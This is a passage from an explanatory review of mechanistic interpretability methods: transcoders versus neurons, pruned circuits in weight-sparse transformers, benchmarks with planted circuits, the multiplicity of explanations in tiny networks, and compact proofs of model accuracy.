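Using the model's own neurons would avoid most of these problems. Transcoders did better than neurons in Anthropic's comparison, but Anthropic only tested neurons after setting their weaker activations to zero. Arora and colleagues, whose circuits for subject-verb agreement appeared in the first section, left the neurons as they were and estimated each one's importance with a better method. Their circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders but reconstruct activations instead of imitating a layer's computation.

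They also repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match those in Lindsey and colleagues' graph: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting each of the other groups, except the one for states, also changed the top answer. In most of the 50 similar questions they tried, changing a single neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of its capital.

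The match with the earlier graph partly reflects selection, since the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions. They also chose a separate steering strength for each group. But the steering results are hard to explain unless the model uses something like Texas as an intermediate step. The method uses the model's own neurons, so it has no error nodes and no substitute model whose accuracy could be doubted. Like the earlier method, it freezes attention patterns when it assigns importance, so it can't explain those patterns.

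### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons and transcoder features are less distinct than they seem, because many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They studied 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and counted a feature as a neuron feature if both its input and output weights closely matched those of one neuron. These were a minority of each transcoder's features but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers, and for up to 83 per cent in the largest model. Early layers had far fewer neuron features.

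If a feature reflects the model's structure, a second training run should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. From their counts, one can work out how many features had a close match in the other run:

| Features in each transcoder | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
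|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | about 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | about 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | about 1% |

The contrast is striking, but Shabalin and Piotrowski overstate it when they write that only neuron features recur. In the largest transcoder, about half of the 22,000 recurring features were not neuron features. These other features may represent something real that is spread over several neurons.

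Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's computation with the model's by measuring how well the two Jacobians align, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. In the simplified absolute-value example, the memorising transcoder would score 0.58 at the repeated input. The Gemma transcoder scored only about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored just as high, and its other features together scored about 0.05. So although the transcoder reproduces the layer's outputs reasonably well, most of what it adds to the neurons seems to have little to do with how the layer computes those outputs.

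This also casts doubt on reconstruction error as a measure of quality. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement model by keeping only the most active neurons and adding a small trained correction. It predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Scores for how easily people or language models can interpret the features are not a reliable alternative. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's two training set-ups, many of the non-neuron features had also stayed close to their starting values.

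Learned features have some advantages over neurons. For 76 per cent of the two-word phrases tested, the transcoder had a feature that responded most strongly to that phrase, while almost no neuron did. In one prompt, transcoder features for "red" combined a few neurons that each had several meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such concepts as units. They tested agreement only for very small changes, not for interventions like the one that produced "Sacramento".

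Shabalin and Piotrowski's main results come from transcoders that imitate one layer at a time, so they apply only indirectly to the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In work they call preliminary, they also studied two small cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Some relationship of this kind is expected, because a neuron writes only at its own layer. But if the cross-layer connections correspond to nothing in the model, the short paths that make Anthropic's graphs readable are partly a product of the method. Methods that split the model's own weights into parts, covered in a later section, are meant to avoid this problem by not using an imitation of the model.

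### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Šekrst and Geld point out that two mechanisms that give the same outputs in every test are equally faithful by any criterion based on outputs, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. They compare the transcoder to a model organism in biology, an animal that researchers study in place of another because it is easier to handle. Conclusions about the other animal depend on how similar the two are, which needs separate evidence.

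The argument is sound, but it slightly understates what a transcoder has to match. Training compares the transcoder with the original model at every layer, not only at the final output. Olah points out that two sorting programs forced to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. Matching every layer leaves less room for a different mechanism, but the mechanism can still differ within each layer. The memorising transcoder, for example, has only one layer to imitate and produces the right output by a different mechanism.

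Interventions answer more of the objection. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers took the features from the transcoder but observed the effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Šekrst and Geld accept that this gives the test some independence, since a substitute that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that do not appear. They think this reduces the problem without removing it, because the features still belong to the transcoder.

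The swap supports some claims better than others. The answer "Sacramento" confirms that the chosen directions carry information about the state, however they were found. It is much weaker evidence for the graph's edges, because a different transcoder could contain the same Texas and California directions but connect them to Dallas differently, and the swap would give the same result. The strength of the interventions is also a concern. Makelov and colleagues showed that an unusual activation can produce the predicted answer through a normally dormant pathway, and Anthropic's researchers often switched features on at activations well above their typical values.

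In a more demanding test, researchers would predict the size of an effect in advance, keep activations in the normal range and let attention respond. Ameisen and colleagues say that a good graph should ideally make it possible to predict how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, and they acknowledge that their tests are much coarser. The more demanding tests would also have to cover many prompts, and each graph already takes considerable time and effort to interpret.

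## Small circuits cut out of transformers with few connections

Transcoders imitate a model in a form that is easier to read, so explanations based on them may describe the transcoder instead of the model. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this risk in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training small transformers that are easier to read from the start because nearly all their weights are zero. They then cut out circuits small enough to fit in a diagram. The connections in these diagrams are the model's own weights, so the explanations are stated in terms of weights. Their weak point is the program that selects which parts of the model to keep.

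### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained to predict Python code. After each training step, all but the largest weights in every matrix are set to zero. Training starts with all the weights and keeps fewer as it goes on, until about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single entries) of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

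Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that performs each one. The parts they could keep or remove, called nodes, are very small: a single neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The search learns a mask, which is an on-off switch for every node:

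1. Give each node a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node stays. Otherwise, freeze its activation at its average over the training data.
2. Run the masked model on the task and compute the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to lower this total, and repeat.
4. At the end, keep just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15.

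A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent (e^−0.15). The model's weights stay fixed, but the search has a lot of freedom. Gao and colleagues ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings.

At the same task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model (one with no weights forced to zero) that predicts code equally well. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability.

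### Closing a string

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and predicts whether a string will end with a single or a double quotation mark, based on the mark that opened it. The earliest MLP layer computes a "quote detector" at the opening mark, which is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Because its query at the last token is nearly constant, the head attends to the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the last token, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

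The four main components of this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that researchers could trace such a circuit without data from the task. But the diagram omits most of the connections of even these unusually clean components.

### The original checks

Gao and colleagues showed that each circuit is sufficient for its task when the rest of the model is frozen at its average, and that removing it ruins the model's performance on that task. They also chose three circuits because they looked simple, interpreted them by hand, and tested the descriptions with activation patching.

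The most convincing check is a prediction about the unpruned sparse model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. In a simplified example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. Two brackets in a 20-token nested list also average 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists. Similarly capable dense models made it too, so the failure alone is weak evidence for this mechanism. But in the sparse model, the errors closely followed the activation of the channel that supposedly stores the average.

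Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, the circuits held up much less well when the discarded nodes were replaced with values from other inputs instead of with averages (mean ablation). They still think mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That argument is plausible for a circuit fixed in advance, but less reassuring when a search can try a huge number of masks and keep the ones that happen to help.

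### A circuit for a task the model never learned

Jacob Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this concern in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 9 February 2026. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

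One of the pronoun tasks is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and similar sentences about women with "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, so that the circuit had to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Training gave the model no reason to learn this rule, so a method that finds only mechanisms the model uses should find no circuit for it. But pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted the nonsense answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

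The search probably found a circuit for the nonsense task because the model already distinguishes men's names from women's, and the search only had to find some combination of existing weights that connects this difference to the wrong words. Drori cites earlier work in which similar masks did well on image tasks even in networks with random weights. The nonsense task is a useful baseline because it shows how small a circuit the search can produce when there is no mechanism to find. The circuit for the real task is about three times smaller, which is some evidence that it reflects something in the model. But with only one nonsense task, it's hard to say how much smaller than the baseline a circuit should be before we trust it.

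### Nodes that change their role

Drori also compared what circuits do on their own with what the same parts do inside the full model. One circuit for the ordinary pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the circuit it attends equally to every token because pruning removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still works because the value nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the sentence mainly moves information about the name. Someone reading the circuit would correctly conclude that the head carries the name's gender but miss how the full model finds the name.

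Individual nodes changed as well:

| Task of the circuit | Node's behaviour in the circuit | Node's behaviour in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "him" or "her" | Negative on women's names | Positive on men's names |
| Choosing "him" or "her" | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Recognising questions | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not distinguish questions at the end of a sentence |

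Pruning can change a node's behaviour without changing its remaining weights, because it removes some of the node's inputs. Suppose a node adds two inputs, one that is −1 on women's names and 0 on men's, and another that is 1 on all names. In the full model, the node is 0 on women's names and 1 on men's. If we remove the second input, the node is −1 on women's names and 0 on men's. A researcher who sees only the circuit would call the node a detector of women's names.

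This would explain the first row of the table, which is the least serious case because the node separates the two genders either way. In the other two rows, the node in the full model doesn't carry the relevant information at the point where the circuit uses it, so the circuit's content claims about these nodes are false, however well it performs.

### Same-gender prompts

Drori's strongest test asks whether a circuit behaves like the model on prompts slightly different from those used for pruning. The task is a simplified version of naming the right person, in which the final pronoun refers to the first name. The search used only sentences with one man's and one woman's name, so two different rules give the right answer:

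| Prompt | Right answer | Gender of the first name | Opposite gender of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | him | her |

The rules give different answers on the second prompt because both its names are men's names. A circuit that uses the second name should get such prompts almost entirely wrong. The original model must rely mainly on the first name, because it scored 81 per cent on same-gender prompts, compared with 89 per cent on opposite-gender ones. These scores are the average probability it gave the right pronoun when choosing between the two.

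Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and orderings of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15 on the opposite-gender prompts. Many of these 77 circuits scored close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second-name rule, while others generalised. All the runs used the same settings, so a researcher who pruned only once could have found either explanation by chance.

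This is more worrying than the low overlap between rival circuits in GPT-2 small, because these circuits give opposite answers to the same prompt. The second-name rule may exist in the full model as a minor influence, which would fit the model's somewhat lower score on same-gender prompts, although Drori didn't test this. Even so, anyone who took such a circuit as an account of the model would expect the model to fail on prompts it usually gets right.

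*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes matching a model's outputs on a task as a necessary condition for matching its algorithm. The same-gender prompts test this condition on inputs that the search never used. They can expose a wrong circuit, but a circuit that passes may still have nodes that play different roles than they do in the model.

### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

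Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the residual stream before other parts of the network use it. The simplest version divides each entry by the root mean square (RMS) of all the entries, which measures their typical size. If the entries are 2, 4, 4 and 8, their squares average 25, so the RMS is 5 and the first entry becomes 2 / 5 = 0.4.

Suppose that first entry favours the right answer and that ten nodes each contribute 0.2 to it. A pruned circuit keeps only one of them, and the other entries shrink by the same factor:

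| | First entry | Other entries | Divided by | First entry after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2 | 4, 4, 8 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Pruned circuit | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pruned circuit with the full model's divisor | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 5 | 0.04 |

The circuit gets the full model's result with a tenth of its signal. Drori found that the residual stream was smaller after pruning, so the final normalisation scaled it up more. To prevent this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved its normalisation divisors and used them in the pruned model, as in the last row. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

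Freezing the divisors did not reliably make the circuits more accurate. On the task with two names, it made circuits from a larger model generalise better to same-gender prompts, but made circuits from a smaller one generalise worse. Drori found this surprising and noted that the search settings, tuned separately for each model and task, may have been lucky in one case and unlucky in the other. Frozen divisors also don't block every way of amplifying a weak signal. Gao and colleagues rescale a circuit's final logits after pruning, and say it's unclear whether that is principled in general.

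### What readable weights leave open

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is a good idea. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the main advantage of sparse training is that it keeps the interactions between a model's parts sparse and free of interference weights, which are connections that arise only because concepts share neurons. Drori's results don't contradict this. But once the pruning algorithm freezes most of the nodes, the remaining weights exactly describe the pruned network, and they describe the full model only if freezing the other nodes doesn't change what the remaining ones do. Researchers have to check this by running both networks on the same prompts and comparing the nodes' activations, because they can't tell from the weights.

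It is also unclear how far the criticism applies to the original circuits. Drori set discarded nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues used averages. They also found that some, but not all, nodes from the string circuit kept a single meaning on ordinary code. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though they describe this example as hand-picked.

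A commenter on Drori's post, apparently from Gao's team, called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning "very crisp". The commenter was surprised by the effect of replacing discarded nodes with zeros, having generally found that replacing them with their averages gave smaller circuits. Another commenter, who works on decomposing weights, had seen similar problems and suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Gao and colleagues still use the phrase "with considerable rigor" to describe their validation.

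Drori mainly advises researchers to stop judging methods only by how small a circuit they find for a given loss, and to check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning is more faithful. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness scores alone can misrank circuits even when they are the same size.

Later work on sparse models has not always included the comparison Drori recommends. One circuit in *Sparse Transformer* predicts "eat" when a hungry character goes looking for something. Setting its hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. This supports the neuron's label, but the scores reported for the whole circuit measure only what it can do alone and what happens when it is removed.

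*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead tries to explain single weights. It tested Gao's coding model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense ones. So sparse training may be worthwhile even if the pruning is flawed. But a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining it doesn't by itself show what it does in a particular circuit.

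## Networks whose true mechanism is known

When Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task that it had never learned, the search found a circuit anyway. Researchers can also run the opposite check by giving a method a network that contains a known mechanism and seeing whether the method finds it. Sometimes they plant the mechanism themselves. In other cases the network is small enough that they can list every explanation of it, or mathematicians completely understand its task.

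### Planting a mechanism

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. For example, it can produce a network that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiler determines what each head and MLP layer does, so nobody has to discover it afterward.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are too unlike trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and no two concepts share neurons, so a search method could do well on it for reasons that don't carry over to ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to follow a given circuit. They built on an existing technique that assigns each variable of a program to a particular head or MLP layer, performs interchange interventions on these variables during training,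 and rewards the network for matching the program's output.

This leaves a loophole, because training never touches the components that have no assigned variable. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and assigns 3x to component A. The network could also contain a component B that outputs x and a component C that outputs 2 − x:

| Swap from x = 5 into x = 1 | Output of the program | Output of the network |
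|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Component A | 17 | 15 + 1 + 1 = 17 |
| Component B | 5 (B has no role in it) | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |

The network passes every test of A, but B and C do something that isn't in the program. The stricter training method of Gupta and colleagues also swaps the unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. They trained each network until it passed both kinds of test on all the validation data. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for naming the right person.

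### Whether planted circuits resemble learned ones

By two measures, these networks are more realistic than compiled ones. The weights that Gupta and colleagues plotted have nearly the same distribution as those in a network trained normally on the same task. Gupta and colleagues also ran a search method on all three kinds of network and ablated the parts it rejected. The effects on accuracy in these networks were closer to those in normally trained networks than the effects in compiled networks were.

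Other properties of these networks are less realistic. Each network does only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. The strict training also prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, which removes much of what makes circuits in GPT-2 small hard to identify, such as backup heads missing from the diagram. The networks also have very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them to perfect scores. These small gradients put gradient-based search methods at a disadvantage they may not have in ordinary models.

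The planted mechanism is also known only at the level of whole heads and MLP layers, since training determined how the weights inside each one carry out its role. Even at that level there is some doubt, because some components outside the circuits affected the output when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero (zero ablation) instead of swapping them. Such a component may contribute a constant, which zeroing removes but swapping preserves. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

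### How well search methods recover planted circuits

If we know the true circuit, we can calculate how often a search method gives a randomly chosen edge from the circuit a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. This number, called the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those that make little difference, performed best. It clearly beat a method that learns a mask over components. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages the gradient over several steps between the old and new activations (integrated gradients) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

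Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included a planted circuit for naming the right person in a larger benchmark. The rest of MIB uses ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit, so it scores circuits by faithfulness instead. It takes circuits of many sizes from each method and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1 on average. If a method's circuits scored 0.9 at every size, this distance would be 0.1. The table compares the two kinds of score on the same task:

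| How the method scores edges | Recovery of the planted circuit (AUROC) | Distance from full faithfulness in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with activations from other prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
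| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Even the best AUROC leaves a lot of room for error. If a network had 10 circuit edges and 990 others, an AUROC of 0.81 would mean that circuit edges ranked, on average, below about 188 of the others. A small circuit taken from the top of the ranking could be mostly wrong edges.

The two columns also rank the methods differently. Real patching gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked the planted circuit's edges worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few prompts, and that an edge's effect on its own poorly predicts its effect in combination with others. Attribution patching with mean ablation came second at finding the planted circuit but was far less faithful than the others in GPT-2 small. A good faithfulness score therefore can't replace a test against a known circuit. The comparison doesn't prove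 that faithfulness is a bad guide to the true circuit, because the networks are different and MIB has only one planted circuit.

Newer results have not filled this gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. None of these has a score for the planted circuit. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when the data was resampled, and another averaged the scores of several methods. Both did well on faithfulness, although the first team's method did worse than a standard method on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

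MIB's second measure gives higher scores to circuits that do the task better, with no upper limit. The winning entry for GPT-2 small scored 2.43 on naming the right person, meaning its circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. A circuit can score higher by omitting the negative name movers, so a high score is not evidence of an accurate explanation.

A separate track tests how well methods locate where a model represents a given variable, such as the continent a city is on. Of the methods Mueller and colleagues tried, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single entries of the activation vectors. In the competition, one team added non-linear steps to the search and raised the average score for the continent variable in Llama 3.1 from 75 to 84 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible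 methods can find variables the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. None of the variables in this track was deliberately built into a model, so the benchmark can't show whether that happened.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

With a planted circuit, researchers know one correct explanation, but not how many wrong ones would pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks so small that a computer could check every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

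They looked for explanations in the two usual ways. First, they deleted every possible combination of parts, kept each sub-network that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. Second, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that represent its intermediate steps, accepting only those that passed every interchange intervention.

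| Question | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What do the neurons in a given circuit compute? | 536 readings per circuit on average |
| Which formula does the network follow? | Both of the two they tested |
| Where are the formula's intermediate steps? | 159 places for the two formulas together |

The first route alone gives 45,543 explanations. The number grows quickly because one neuron can often be interpreted as several different gates. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Six neurons with two interpretations each would have 64 combined interpretations, although the behavior of later neurons rules some of them out.

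Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first route, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second. These counts are too low because the search skipped the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

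The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same formula in different neurons, but both locations are correct if one layer computes a value and the next passes it on. An explanation of a network with only two binary inputs also has few ways to be wrong. Still, some of the explanations differ in the formula itself. This ambiguity comes from criteria that many descriptions can meet, not from missing information about the network, since the researchers had access to every weight.

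Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since many candidates are equally simple or differ by a single neuron. Méloux and colleagues suggest either settling for explanations that are useful for prediction and control, or requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit. Mahale and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits discovered in language models also vary a lot. The counts can't be carried over to those models, though, because nobody can list the alternative explanations.

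### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

Researchers disagreed about how networks combine permutations, even though the task is mathematically well understood and they can describe each candidate mechanism exactly. A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. For example, swapping the first two letters of ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. There are 120 permutations of five items and so 14,400 ordered pairs. A network with one hidden layer can learn to combine every pair correctly.

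Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation as a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. For five items, the most common choice is a set of 4 × 4 matrices. In the proposed mechanism, the network:

1. looks up the matrices for the two input permutations, a and b
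2. multiplies them in the hidden layer to get the matrix for the combined permutation, ab
3. multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c, and uses the sum of the diagonal entries as c's logit

If c is correct, the last product is the identity matrix. Its diagonal entries add up to 4, the highest possible value.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and found a different mechanism. They noticed that the inputs to most neurons take only a few distinct values, which depend on where a permutation moves certain items. (The sets of permutations that share a value are called cosets.) One neuron, for instance, tests whether the combined permutation moves the item in position 5 to position 1. The permutation applied first takes this item to some middle position, and the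 second brings the item from some middle position to position 1:

| Middle position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first permutation | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from the second permutation | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs cancel only if the middle positions match, in which case the item ends up in position 1. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active, which shows that the item does not end up there. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the sum is negative. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, are enough to identify any permutation.

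### Evidence that fits both accounts

Both teams intervened on their networks and reported that the results supported their own account. Chughtai and colleagues' evidence looks especially strong, but a network that worked by position tests would have produced much the same results:

| Result | Why it doesn't decide between the accounts |
|---|---|
| Removing the 4 × 4 matrix for ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55 | The matrix contains the same information as the 25 statements about which item goes where |
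| Replacing the hidden neurons with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70% | The output layer can use these entries, however the hidden layer produces them |
| The formula in step 3, applied to two kinds of matrix, explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits | For the 4 × 4 matrices, the formula counts the items that c and ab move to the same place, and subtracts 1 |

The first row follows from how the 4 × 4 matrices are constructed. A 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones can record where a permutation moves each item. Each entry of the 4 × 4 matrix is a weighted sum of the table's entries, and each entry of the table is a constant plus a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. An ablation that removes either the matrix or the table therefore removes both.

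Chughtai and colleagues looked at weights as well as activations, and found that the weights from the input lay almost entirely in the space spanned by the matrices the network used. But this finding again describes only what information is present, and the position tests use the same space, so it does not separate the accounts. Separating them required working out where in that space each neuron's weights lie.

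Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did this and found structure that both earlier teams had missed. For five items, the network has learned five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the 4 × 4 matrices merely swap these points around. Each neuron belongs to a pair of points, p and q. If M(x) is the matrix for permutation x, the neuron's activation on inputs x and y is

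ReLU(p · M(x)a − a · M(y)q)

where a is a direction that the neurons for all 25 pairs share. The neuron then changes the logit of each possible answer z by −p · M(z)q times its activation, which counts most heavily against answers that move q to p. If the correct answer moves q to p, the two terms inside the brackets cancel and the neuron stays silent.

The formula explains what each team saw. The weights consist of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues said, but no separate step multiplies the two input matrices. The inputs take only five values, as Stander and colleagues said, because each matrix can only move a point to one of five places. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for certain kinds of matrix, this mechanism always gives the right answer the highest logit.

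An explanation of one such network doesn't fully describe another. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and the networks used different sets of matrices.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues also wanted a test that could rank the three accounts. They used compact proofs, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had introduced earlier that year in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A researcher writes a program that uses an explanation of the weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. This minimum must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

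Suppose a simplified network works exactly as the explanation says, and its logit for the right answer is 5 higher than for any other answer. If each of the real network's logits differs from the simplified network's by at most 2, the right answer's logit could be 2 lower and another answer's 2 higher. The right answer's logit would still be highest by at least 1, so the program can count this input as correct. If the logits could differ by as much as 3, the program has to count the input as wrong, even if the real network gets it right.

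The program could instead run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. A good explanation should allow a shorter calculation that still guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. Gross and colleagues measure both the length of the calculation and the gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy.

They tested this on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, which read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The evidence for this is in the weights. When Gross and colleagues broke down the matrix that determines attention between numbers into simple patterns, the strongest pattern, which tracks the size of the number, was about 600 times as large as the next. They then wrote 102 proof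 strategies, some of which appear here:

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Nothing | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The network splits into three separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to | 70.2% | 2 million |
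| Sub-cubic, with cruder arithmetic | The same | 34.9% | 2 million |

The cubic proof saves so much work because the head averages over what it attends to. If the network is right whenever the largest number appears with one kind of smaller number, it is also right when several kinds appear. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

Better explanations tended to give tighter guarantees. The 151 networks differ in how closely a single pattern describes their attention, and among proofs of the same kind, guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher when the match was closer. For the proofs with the clearest trend, the match accounted for 41 per cent of the variation. But the last two rows use the same explanation, and a better way of adding up two terms doubled the guarantee. A weak guarantee can therefore result from an unskilful proof as much as from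 a poor explanation. A proof can also give a strong guarantee while revealing little about the mechanism, since the cubic proof reaches 95 per cent without using the fact that attention grows with the size of the number.

### Noise that nobody can explain

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that looks like random noise. A proof has to assume that errors combine in the most harmful way unless the explanation gives a reason why they don't. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are random.

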